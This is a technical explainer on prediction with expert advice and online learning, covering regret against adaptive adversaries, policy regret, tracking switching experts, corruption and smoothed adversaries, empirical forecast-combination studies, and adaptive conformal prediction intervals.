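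Comparing several forecasters is often more practical than testing one alone. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed time. But Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if none of the forecasters is informed, they can all pass a comparative test with false forecasts, even without coordinating. So a comparative test can reliably identify an informed forecaster only if we already know there is one.

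Others question whether a pass or fail is useful. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* objects that the literature on tests doesn't specify how anyone benefits from learning whether an expert is informed. It appeals to decision theory, in which information is valuable for the decisions it improves. Foster and Hart (2023) recommend judging expertise by squared loss instead of calibration. Squared loss distinguishes between the two calibrated forecasters in the earlier table, only one of whom knows the pattern.

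Foster and Hart also show how to use an informed but badly calibrated forecaster. A listener who hears each forecast before making their own can achieve an average squared loss lower than the forecaster's by about the amount due to miscalibration. If the forecaster announces 0.1 before every dry day and 0.9 before every rainy one, a listener who records what followed each forecast can learn to announce 0 and 1 instead.

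## Adversaries that react and experts whose skill changes

A forecaster who adds noise to the experts' records can draw it once for the whole game or draw new noise in every round. A single draw is safe against a sequence of outcomes fixed in advance, but not against an opponent who reacts to the forecaster's choices.

### One noise draw or many

Suppose there are two experts, A and B, and 1,000 rounds. In each round, one expert loses 1 and the other loses nothing. The player subtracts exponential noise with mean 27 from each expert's total loss and follows the expert with the smaller result. Let $D$ be A's total loss minus B's, and let $g$ be A's noise minus B's. The player picks A when $D<g$ and B otherwise.

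On a fixed sequence, the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses in each round. Each round's expected loss depends on $D$ and on the distribution of $g$, but not on whether the player reuses $g$ later. The player therefore has the same expected total loss whether they draw $g$ once or 1,000 times.

Reusing one draw is riskier than making fresh draws, though. Suppose A and B lose in turn, starting with A, so that $D$ alternates between 0 and 1. If the player reuses one draw, there is a 1.8 per cent chance that $g$ lies between 0 and 1, in which case the player is wrong every time and loses 1,000. Otherwise the player stays with one expert and loses 500, so the average loss is 509. With fresh draws the average loss is also 509, but the standard deviation is at most 16.

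A reacting opponent can make the unlikely disaster nearly certain. Suppose the player's reused $g$ is 3.4. The opponent can't see it, but starts by giving A the loss in every round and watching which expert the player picks. The player picks A while $D$ is 0, 1, 2 and 3, then switches to B when $D$ reaches 4. The opponent now knows that $g$ is between 3 and 4. Since $D$ is always a whole number, this is enough to predict every later choice. From then on, the opponent gives the loss to whichever expert the player is about to pick. After 1,000 rounds the player has lost 999, A has lost 502 and B has lost 498, so the regret is 501.

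Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, prove that fresh draws restore the guarantee. Let $x_t$ be the experts' losses in round $t$ and $q_t$ the noise. The player's loss $u_t$ depends on $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and on $q_t$ alone. Suppose we have already proved, for every fixed sequence, that

$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t\right]\le F(x_1,\dots,x_T),$$

where the bound $F$ depends only on the experts' losses. A reacting opponent wants to push the player's expected loss above the expected value of $F$.

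The argument works backwards from the last round. By then, the earlier draws have fixed the player's loss so far, so the choice of $x_T$ affects only $F$ and the player's loss in round $T$, which depends on a new draw. The most damaging $x_T$ therefore depends on the experts' past losses but not on the player's past choices. The same reasoning applies to round $T-1$, and so on back to round 1. This means some sequence written down in advance is as damaging as any plan that reacts to the player's choices, and the bound already covers that sequence. In the example with two experts, Kalai and Vempala's bound limits the expected regret to 39 if the player draws fresh noise.

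The argument fails at the first step if the player reuses a draw, because past choices then contain information about the noise in the last round. Hutter and Poland point out that it also fails in bandit problems, where the player's past choices determine which losses the player has seen.

Fresh draws also make a large loss much less likely. If the expected loss is 5,000, Hutter and Poland's bound implies that the actual loss has at least a 96 per cent chance of being within 245 of that.

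### A forecast that causes a bank run

The bound $F$ uses the losses that occurred. If the outcomes respond to the forecasts, following another expert might have led to different outcomes, which regret does not account for.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a forecast of "run" or "calm" for one bank every week. One expert always says "run" and another always says "calm". Depositors leave their money in the bank the week after a forecast of "calm", but the week after a forecast of "run" they withdraw some of it, which causes a run 60 per cent of the time. The forecaster follows the first expert for 100 weeks, and 60 of those weeks have a run.

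| Expert | Errors on the outcomes that occurred | Errors if the forecaster had published this expert's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Always "run" | 40 | 40 |
| Always "calm" | 60 | 0 |

The forecaster made 40 errors, as many as the better expert in the middle column, so the regret is zero. But publishing "calm" every week would have prevented all the runs and all the errors. Neither column includes the damage from the 60 runs, because the loss measures only accuracy.

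A no-regret algorithm can get stuck in the worse state. If Hedge starts with equal weights, it publishes "run" half the time. Runs then occur in about 30 per cent of weeks, so weight moves to "calm". But if "run" ever has more than five sixths of the weight, runs occur in more than half of weeks, and the weight on "run" tends to grow.

Arora and colleagues describe the usual benchmark as the loss in a peculiar situation where the opponent reacts to the player's actual choices while the player secretly makes different ones. They note that a player can achieve low regret by making the competitors look bad. Publishing "run" does this to the calm expert.

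None of this matters if the forecasts don't affect the outcomes. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, give the example of an investor whose trades are too small to affect the market. Ordinary regret is the right measure for that investor, but not for a fund large enough to move prices.

### Policy regret

Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ after the choices $x_1,\dots,x_t$, and let $X_t$ be the player's actual choice. Arora and colleagues define policy regret as

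$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right]-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

The benchmark is now the loss the player would have had if it had chosen $y$ in every round and the opponent had reacted to those choices. In the bank example, the policy regret is 40. Against an oblivious adversary, policy regret equals ordinary regret.

No player can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. To prove this, let $y$ be an action that the player chooses in round 1 with probability $p>0$. The opponent gives every action loss 0 in round 1. If the player chose $y$, the opponent gives every action loss 1 in every later round; otherwise all losses remain 0. The player's expected loss is $p(T-1)$, while always playing some other action would have given a loss of 0. With two actions, the opponent can choose $y$ so that $p\ge\tfrac12$, so the policy regret is at least $(T-1)/2$.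 Ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each round.

Policy regret can grow more slowly than $T$ if the opponent's memory is limited, meaning that the loss depends only on the current action and the last $m$ actions. Arora and colleagues achieve this by dividing the game into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, where $\tau>m$. The player repeats one action throughout a block and then reports the average loss to an ordinary no-regret algorithm, which chooses the action for the next block. The opponent may still be reacting to the previous block for the first $m$ rounds, but after that the losses are those of a player who has always used the current action. If the algorithm's regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the policy regret is at most

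$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

When $R(J)$ grows like $\sqrt J$, blocks of about $T^{1/3}$ rounds give policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. With two actions, an adversary with a one-round memory, and a standard bandit algorithm, the bound after a million rounds is about 42,700, or 0.043 per round. In the bank example, the forecaster would publish "calm" for several weeks in a row and see the runs stop.

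The table shows how fast the smallest achievable policy regret grows, ignoring logarithms, as Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues reported it in 2013.

| Opponent | Player sees every action's loss | Player sees only the chosen action's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Oblivious, with a charge of 1 for each change of action | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers the last action | between $\sqrt T$ and $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
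| Remembers a fixed number of actions, at least two | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Unlimited memory | $T$ | $T$ |

Kalai and Vempala's lazy updates achieve $\sqrt T$ in the second row when the player sees every loss, because they rarely change the decision. A player who sees only one loss per round can't do as well. To prove this, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues let the losses of two actions follow the same random walk, with a constant gap of $T^{-1/3}$ between them. The player learns nothing about which action is better by staying with one, and needs about $T^{2/3}$ switches to find out, each of which adds to the player's loss. Their lower bounds of $T^{2/3}$ allow the losses to drift outside any fixed range.

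Low policy regret and low ordinary regret can also conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) addresses whether a player with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret. A repeated prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample. Suppose the opponent copies the player's last move, and the player's losses are as follows.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0.3 | 1 |
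| Player defects | 0 | 0.7 |

A player who always cooperates loses 0.3 per round, and one who always defects loses 0.7 in each round after the first, so cooperation has no policy regret. But defecting against the moves the opponent actually made would have given zero loss, so cooperation has an ordinary regret of 0.3 per round. A player with no ordinary regret has to defect in nearly every round and ends up losing about 0.7 per round.

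### Two seasons

The best single expert can be a poor standard even when the weather doesn't depend on the forecasts. If it rains for 100 days and then stays dry for 100 days, the experts "always rain" and "always dry" are each right only half the time.

| Forecaster | Total absolute loss over 200 days |
|---|---|
| Always rain | 100 |
| Always dry | 100 |
| Hedge, with $\eta=1$ | 100.5 |
| Fixed share, with $\eta=1$ and $\alpha=0.02$ | 8.3 |
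| Rain for 100 days, then dry | 0 |

Hedge has a regret of only 0.5, but it is wrong on almost every day of the dry season because the dry expert is 100 points behind by day 100 and takes the whole season to catch up.

A stricter benchmark divides the game into segments and uses the best expert for each. It can switch experts at any time, but only $k$ times in total. Without a limit, it could pick whichever of these two experts is right each day and never be wrong, which no forecaster can guarantee. The $k$-extended envelopes instead made the choice of action depend on recent outcomes.

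Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compete with this benchmark by adding one step to exponential weights. Their fixed-share algorithm works as follows after each round:

1. Update the probabilities as Hedge does, and call the results $v_i$.

2. Take a share $\alpha$ of every expert's probability and divide the total equally among all $N$ experts, so that the new probabilities are

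$$(1-\alpha)v_i+\frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

No expert's probability can then fall below $\alpha/N$. In the two-season example, the dry expert's probability is still 1.6 per cent when the rain stops, and it passes one half on the fifth dry day.

The regret bound follows from treating every possible sequence of experts as an expert in its own right. There are $N^T$ sequences. Give each one a starting weight by imagining that the first expert is a random draw, and that on each later day there is a probability $\alpha$ of drawing again. A sequence with $k$ switches then has a weight of at least

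$$\frac1N\left(\frac{\alpha}{N}\right)^k(1-\alpha)^{T-1-k}.$$

Fixed share makes the same forecasts as exponential weights over all these sequences, but it stores only $N$ numbers. For exponential weights, the regret to an expert with starting weight $\pi$ is at most $\ln(1/\pi)/\eta+\eta T/8$ when losses lie between 0 and 1. The regret to the best sequence with $k$ switches is therefore at most

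$$\frac1\eta\left[(k+1)\ln N+k\ln\frac1\alpha+(T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right]+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

In *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) prove the same bound with a different proof. The best $\alpha$ is $k/(T-1)$, the benchmark's switching rate. For logarithmic loss we can set $\eta=1$ and drop the last term, so the regret is of order $k\ln N+k\ln(T/k)$. The table gives the bounds for ten experts and 10,000 rounds, with the best $\alpha$ and $\eta$ for each number of switches.

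| Switches | Losses between 0 and 1 | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 272 | 15 |
| 10 | 723 | 104 |
| 100 | 1,991 | 793 |
| 1,000 | 5,271 | 5,556 |

The bounds with no switches are the same as those for Hedge and the Bayesian mixture. With 1,000 switches, the bound for losses between 0 and 1 is more than half a point per round, which is nearly useless.

Fixed share also protects a forecaster who will be judged on an unknown stretch of the game. With two experts and suitable settings, its regret relative to the best single expert is at most 38 on every stretch of up to 365 days.

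### Experts who return and experts who learn

In seasonal weather, the same few experts keep returning as the best, but fixed share adds $\ln N$ to its regret bound each time it has to find one of them again. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, divide the shared weight according to the algorithm's past probabilities instead of equally, so an expert who did well last winter regains weight quickly this winter.

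Bousquet and Warmuth interpret the regret bound under losses such as the logarithmic loss as the length of a message that describes the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark alternates between two out of a million experts over 10,000 days, with 99 switches. Naming one of the million for each of the 100 segments takes 1,382 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Naming the two experts once, and then specifying which of them is next, takes only 96. The times of the switches add about 552, and the bound for Bousquet and Warmuth's method includes roughly twice that amount. The total still falls from about 1,930 nats to 1,200, but with only a thousand experts there would be almost no reduction.

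Experts who learn raise a further problem. An expert who forecasts the share of rainy days so far would begin the dry season by forecasting 100 per cent and end it near 50 per cent. A copy that started learning on day 101, the first dry day, would do much better. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, consider benchmarks in which each expert learns only from its own segment. An algorithm could compete with these benchmarks by starting a new copy of every expert each day, but its total computing time over $T$ days would grow like $T^2$. Koolen and van Erven avoid this growth for experts that are hidden Markov models, which assume that an unseen state changes at random from day to day. Their method requires knowing how the experts work, because an expert's published forecasts don't show what a fresh copy would have forecast.

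### Mostly random data with some corruption

A forecaster who plans for the worst sequence may give up a lot if the data are nearly random. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, use a condition that covers the cases in between. One expert is better than every other by at least $\Delta$ per round on average, apart from a total corruption of $C$. Let $S$ be the total probability that the forecaster gives to the other experts over all rounds, on average. The condition is that the regret $R$ satisfies

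$$R\ge\Delta S-C.$$

If the losses are independent draws from one distribution with a unique best expert, this holds with $C=0$.

To see what the condition is worth, take a version of Hedge that tunes its own learning rate. For losses between 0 and 1, such methods have a regret of at most about $\sqrt{aS}$, where $a$ is a multiple of $\ln N$. Since $S$ is at most $(R+C)/\Delta$, we have $R^2\le a(R+C)/\Delta$, and solving for $R$ gives

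$$R\le\frac a\Delta+\sqrt{\frac{aC}{\Delta}}.$$

This bound doesn't grow with $T$, and it grows only with the square root of the corruption $C$. With ten experts, $\Delta=0.1$ and $a=4\ln N$, the bound is 92 without corruption and 188 with $C=100$. Hedge's worst-case bound for a million rounds is 1,073. The forecaster doesn't need to know $\Delta$ or $C$, and if the data are fully adversarial, the regret is still of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

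Shibukawa and Ito extend such double guarantees to unbounded losses, such as those of trading strategies. If the expected squared loss is at most $\theta$, regret of order $\sqrt{\theta T\ln N}$ is possible against an adversary, and of order $\theta\ln N/\Delta$ without corruption. Their new results also cover heavier tails, for which the expected squared loss may be infinite. The worst-case regret then grows faster than $\sqrt T$. For example, if only the expected value of the loss raised to the power 1.5 is bounded, the best possible rate is $T^{2/3}$.

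Corruption can also change what the forecaster sees but not the true losses, as when someone mislabels the data. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, study this problem when a decision can be any vector, however large, and the forecaster sees possibly false slopes of the loss function. If the forecaster knows a limit on the true slopes, the bound on its regret to any fixed decision is proportional to $\sqrt T+k$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $k$ measures the total corruption. Over 10,000 rounds, corruption of up to about 100 therefore at most doubles the bound.

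### Smoothed adversaries

Another way to limit the opponent is to stop it from choosing each day's conditions exactly. Suppose the forecaster sees the air pressure each day, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each of infinitely many experts predicts rain whenever the pressure is below its own threshold. An opponent that can set the pressure exactly can pick a value in the middle of the thresholds that have made no mistakes, toss a coin to decide the weather, and repeat this the next day with the thresholds that were right. The forecaster is wrong half the time on average, while at least one threshold is right every day.

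Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, study opponents who must draw each day's pressure from a distribution whose density is at most $1/\sigma$ times that of a base distribution. With $\sigma=1$ the pressures are independent draws from the base distribution, and as $\sigma$ approaches zero the opponent becomes unrestricted. If the base is uniform and $\sigma=0.01$, the opponent can't confine the pressure to an interval shorter than 0.01, and after seven halvings the interval of remaining thresholds is shorter than that.

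A forecaster who knows that the base is uniform can run Hedge on a million evenly spaced thresholds. Over 10,000 days, its regret to the best of them is at most 263. With more than 99 per cent probability, at most 11 of the pressures fall between any two neighbouring thresholds, so the best threshold on the list makes at most 11 more errors than the best possible threshold. The forecaster's regret to the best possible threshold is then at most about 0.027 per day, even though the opponent still chooses the weather freely. *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression* (2025) describes the general result as making online learning as easy as learning from a batch of data.

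If the forecaster doesn't know the base distribution, evenly spaced thresholds may be in the wrong places. Liu and Roy use the data seen so far to choose their list of experts, and update it in stages. They use logarithmic loss and assume that one fixed rule in the class gives the true probabilities. For a class with about $d$ adjustable parameters, the regret is of order $\sqrt{dT/\sigma}$, ignoring logarithms. With $d=1$, $\sigma=0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, this is about 1,000. Lower rates are possible when the forecaster knows the base distribution, and Liu and Roy prove that knowing it does give an advantage in general.

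Voitovych and Block, whose method also handles an unknown base, again rely on noise. Part of their proof analyzes exponential weights with a learning rate that does not depend on the length of the game. Against an unrestricted adversary, standard bounds require a rate that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. In their setting, normally distributed noise keeps the forecasts stable enough for low regret even with a constant rate.

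## Tests on real forecasts

A worst-case bound is useful in practice only if it is small compared with the differences between real forecasters. The table gives the bounds from earlier sections for ten experts, divided by the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Hedge, any loss between 0 and 1 | Bayesian mixture, logarithmic loss | Aggregating algorithm, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.107 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
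| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.0023 | 0.0012 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.00023 | 0.00012 |

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a proposed benchmark for AI forecasters, collects published squared-loss scores on real yes-or-no questions. In these older results, the best language models scored about 0.12 and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored about 0.10. The possible advantage over a busy betting market is typically only 0.01 to 0.03.

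For a gap of 0.02 to be noticeable, the regret per question should be smaller than 0.02. Hedge's bound falls below that after about 2,900 questions, or nearly eight years at one question a day. The squared-loss bound does so after 58 questions, or about two months.

### Bookmakers and football fans

Vovk and Zhdanov tested the aggregating algorithm on bookmakers' odds for 6,473 English football matches and 10,087 tennis matches. They first turned the odds into probabilities. If a bookmaker pays 1.9 times the stake for a home win, 3.4 times for a draw and 3.8 times for an away win, the inverses are 0.53, 0.29 and 0.26. These add up to 1.08 because the bookmaker keeps a margin. Dividing by 1.08 gives probabilities of 0.49, 0.27 and 0.24.

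The table shows each method's largest regret at any point in the data, using Brier's original version of squared loss.

| Method | Football, 8 bookmakers | Tennis, 4 bookmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregating algorithm | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Bound for the aggregating algorithm | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| Hedge, with the best learning rate in hindsight | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Follow the leader | 2.80 | 1.56 |
| Plain average | 2.54 | 3.79 |

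The bound is fairly tight for tennis, and the other methods' regret exceeded it only slightly. Over all the tennis matches, the plain average's regret was at most 0.0004 per match. Even follow the leader did well, probably because the bookmakers quoted similar odds, so each change of leader added little loss. There was also no adversary choosing the results to exploit those changes.

In *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions*, Dani, Madani and colleagues (2012) studied experts who differed much more, the participants in an online contest to forecast 1,319 American football games over five seasons. Each forecast earned $100-400(p-y)^2$ points, so always forecasting 50 per cent would have scored zero. The median participant finished below zero in every season.

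Dani and colleagues compared the plain average with a version of the weighting method of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues and with their own method, Variance. Variance gives less weight to participants who are often far from the consensus, and doesn't use the game results directly. The table shows each method's regret relative to that season's top participant, with scores converted to squared loss. The last column gives the aggregating algorithm's bound for the same number of experts.

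| Season | Participants | Plain average | Weights from past losses | Variance | Aggregating algorithm's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 625 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 3.22 |
| 2001 | 786 | 2.18 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 3.33 |
| 2002 | 1,257 | 1.94 | 2.09 | 1.78 | 3.57 |
| 2003 | 1,969 | 2.30 | 1.94 | 1.80 | 3.79 |
| 2004 | 2,231 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 3.86 |

The plain average has no worst-case guarantee, but its regret was well below the bound every season. The weights based on past losses beat it in three of the five seasons. However, Dani and colleagues had used the first four seasons to choose that method's settings, and in 2004, the only season they had not used, it did slightly worse than the average. They suggest that the method often gave large weights to aggressive participants who were right in the early games and lost heavily later. The Variance method has no settings to choose,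 and it beat the average every season.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists had noticed long before that plain averages forecast well. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the subject to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. Many later studies found that combining forecasts often works better than relying on one. In 1989 Clemen asked why the simple average was so robust. Stock and Watson named the puzzle in 2004, after repeatedly finding that simple combinations outperformed sophisticated adaptive ones.

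The best-known explanation is that estimating the weights adds error. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises Smith and Wallis's argument that a plain average can beat weights estimated from data if the best weights are close to equal.

Suppose two forecasts have independent errors with mean zero and variances of 1 and 1.2. If the first forecast has weight $w$, the expected squared error of the combination is

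$$w^2+1.2(1-w)^2.$$

Equal weights give 0.550. The best weight, $w=0.545$, gives 0.545, which is less than 1 per cent better. An estimated weight beats equal weights only if it is within about 0.045 of the best one. Estimating it that closely typically takes about 120 past forecasts if the errors are normally distributed.

Equal weights do badly when one forecast is much worse than the other. If the second variance is 4 instead of 1.2, equal weights give a combined variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the first forecast alone. The best weight on the first forecast is now 0.8, which gives a combined variance of 0.8, and even a rough estimate of that weight beats equal weights.

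*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, cites work by Elliott showing that the possible gain from optimal weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that such gains are hard to detect, because two combinations of the same forecasts must have surprisingly different weights before a standard test can detect a difference in their accuracy. A study that finds no significant difference may therefore have too little data.

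### When the average beats every expert

Because averaging reduces squared loss when experts disagree, the average can beat every expert if they are about equally good and make different mistakes.

Suppose it rains on each of 100 days. Expert A announces 100 per cent on odd days and 40 per cent on even days, and expert B does the reverse. Each expert has a total squared loss of 18. The average of their forecasts is always 70 per cent, for a total loss of 9. A forecaster with no regret relative to the best expert may still lose 18, twice as much as someone who averages the two forecasts.

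The football contest could produce a good average from poor forecasters because averaging smoothed out the extreme probabilities that many participants announced too often. Dani and colleagues averaged the forecasts of only those participants who finished each season with a score below zero, and the result would have ranked between 23rd and 78th in the contest. In a single season, the top participant still beat the average of everyone. But among the roughly 100 people who played for several seasons, the average beat the top participant in two of the three periods tested.

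Averaging also improves AI forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the average of ten language-model forecasts had a substantially lower squared loss than one of the ten chosen at random.

A forecaster who wants to do nearly as well as the average forecast can add it as another expert. In the example, with A, B and their average as the three experts, the aggregating algorithm loses at most $9+\tfrac12\ln3=9.55$. With ten experts, adding the average raises the regret bound only from 1.15 to 1.20.

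The forecaster can also compete with every fixed weighted combination of the experts at once. Let $\hat y$ be the forecast, $y$ the outcome and $m$ the forecast of some fixed mixture. For squared loss,

$$(\hat y-y)^2-(m-y)^2\le2(\hat y-y)(\hat y-m).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $m$, so its sum over all rounds is largest when the mixture puts all its weight on one expert. The forecaster can therefore run exponential weights with $2(\hat y-y)x_i$ as the loss of an expert who forecasts $x_i$. Low regret to the best expert on these losses implies low regret to every mixture on the original losses. Researchers call this the gradient trick.

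For example, suppose one expert forecasts 17 degrees and another 22, the combined forecast is 21, and the temperature turns out to be 20. Ordinary exponential weights would shift weight to the expert who said 22, whose error was smaller. The gradient trick shifts weight to the one who said 17, because the combined forecast was too warm and giving the colder forecast more weight would have lowered it.

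### Electricity and temperature

Three studies tested methods that compete with mixtures. In *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012), the experts were 24 statistical models of French electricity demand. Every day at noon for 320 days, the models forecast demand for each half-hour of the next 24 hours. Some models made no forecasts in periods they weren't suited to.

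Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part I*, combined eleven temperature forecasts at 33 French weather stations over almost three and a half years. They chose the best expert in hindsight separately for each station and each lead time (the time between forecast and outcome).

In *AdaWeather*, Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026) combined five systems that forecast a range of possible temperatures over India in 2024 and 2025. They scored forecasts by applying squared loss to the forecast probability that the temperature would be at most $z$, then summing over all $z$.

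The French results in the table are root mean squared errors, in gigawatts for electricity and degrees for temperature. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Method | French electricity | French temperature | Indian temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.724 | 1.41 | 0.699 |
| Best single expert | 0.782 | 1.37 | 0.583 |
| Online method that competes with single experts | 0.724 | 1.27 | 0.537 |
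| Online method that competes with mixtures | 0.640 | 1.25 | 0.515 |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 0.683 | 1.23 | not given |

The methods that compete with mixtures beat both the plain average and the best expert in all three studies. The plain average did worst in India, where the experts' scores ranged from 0.583 to 1.193. For French electricity, the online method beat the best fixed mixture because its weights could change during the year. A version of fixed share, which allows switches between experts, lowered the error further, to 0.623.

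Devaine and colleagues ran many learning rates side by side and used whichever had the smallest loss so far, instead of the rate that minimises the worst-case bound. This is follow the leader applied to learning rates, and they have no guarantee for it. The rate that minimises the bound is about one millionth in their problem, because it allows for errors as large as total demand, up to 93 gigawatts. At that rate, if one model's squared error were larger than another's by 1 in every half-hour of the study, its weight relative to the other model would fall by only about 1.5 per cent. In practice, that rate gave the same forecast as the plain average.

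Pfitzner and colleagues also consider the adversarial setting too pessimistic for temperature, since the atmosphere doesn't react to forecasts. Their preferred method, Bernstein online aggregation, adjusts a separate learning rate for each expert and had an error of 1.24 degrees. The method was significantly better than the best expert at every station and lead time, and better than the plain average in 99.7 per cent of cases. Météo-France, the French weather service, has used it for several years with a 60-day record.

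The methods' main weakness was that they reacted slowly to unusual weather. For about ten days one December in Chamonix, in the Alps, all but two of the experts predicted temperatures that were too warm. Those two usually predicted temperatures that were too cold, and the methods gave them almost no weight because of their poor long-run records. Using only the last 500 days didn't solve the problem. Pfitzner and colleagues suggest trying methods that compete with sequences of experts.

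Dhanuka and colleagues prove that their method's regret to the best fixed mixture of $N$ experts is at most

$$\frac{(b-a)(N-1)}{2}\ln T+C,$$

where temperatures lie between $a$ and $b$ and $C$ doesn't depend on $T$. With five experts, a range of 40 degrees and 730 days, the first term alone is 0.72 per day. This is more than the method's entire average loss of 0.515, so the bound can't explain why it did so well. Adding a neural network trained on earlier years as another expert lowered the loss to 0.503.

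### Intervals that adjust after each miss

A temperature forecaster may give an interval that should contain the actual temperature on 90 per cent of days. Conformal prediction builds such intervals from the past errors of any forecasting method. If 90 per cent of past errors were below 3 degrees, for example, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 3 degrees. The method is reliable if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, but it can fail when conditions change.

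Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after every outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, here 0.1. On day $t$ the forecaster uses a width that would have covered a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors. The forecaster then sets

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With their step size of $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

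If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the forecaster announces an infinite interval, which can't miss. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss. This keeps $\alpha_t$ between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates gives $\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1=\gamma\sum_t(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$, and therefore

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

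This guarantee holds on every sequence of outcomes. The forecaster doesn't need to randomise, because the interval can become infinite, and then even an opponent who knows it can't choose an outcome outside it. Starting from $\alpha_1=0.1$, the miss rate after $T$ days is within $181/T$ of the target. That is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 days, but after 1,000 days the miss rate could still be as high as 28 per cent.

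Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of twelve stocks, with a target of 90 per cent coverage, measured over periods of 500 trading days. If each day had an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss, coverage over 500 days would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The adaptive method performed well on all twelve stocks. On the four stocks they show in detail, its coverage stayed within the variation expected from independent misses, while the coverage of a method with fixed $\alpha_t$ strayed far from the target. For example, the fixed method failed on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

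*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that coverage alone doesn't make intervals useful. A forecaster could reach 90% coverage without looking at any data, by announcing an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth. The adaptive method can end up doing almost the same. If every outcome falls outside every finite interval, $\alpha_t$ drops below zero, and from then on the method announces nine infinite intervals for each finite one that misses. Its coverage is exactly on target, but the intervals contain no information.

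Low regret doesn't guarantee coverage. The usual loss for an interval's half-width is the quantile loss. For 90 per cent coverage, this loss is 0.9 per degree when the half-width is too small and 0.1 per degree when it is too large. Suppose every error is 2 degrees and the forecaster announces a half-width of 1.99. The interval misses every day, but the loss is only 0.009 per day. If the shortfall keeps shrinking towards zero, so does the average regret, but coverage stays at zero. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that even low regret over every stretch of time doesn't guarantee coverage.

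A stricter form of regret does imply coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) replaces each quantile loss with a linear loss of the same slope, as in the gradient trick. The slope is $-0.9$ after a miss and $0.1$ after a success, so the slopes add up to zero exactly when coverage is 90 per cent. If their sum is far from zero, some very large or very small fixed width would have a much lower total loss. Low regret against such widths therefore forces coverage towards the target, provided that the errors don't grow too quickly.

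Short intervals and exact coverage can also conflict. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) compares a forecaster's intervals with the shortest fixed interval that would have achieved the target coverage. If the data are exchangeable, a forecaster can come close to the target with intervals no longer than that one. Srinivas proves that if a method keeps its average interval length within a given multiple of this benchmark on arbitrary sequences, it must miss more often than the target allows on some of them.
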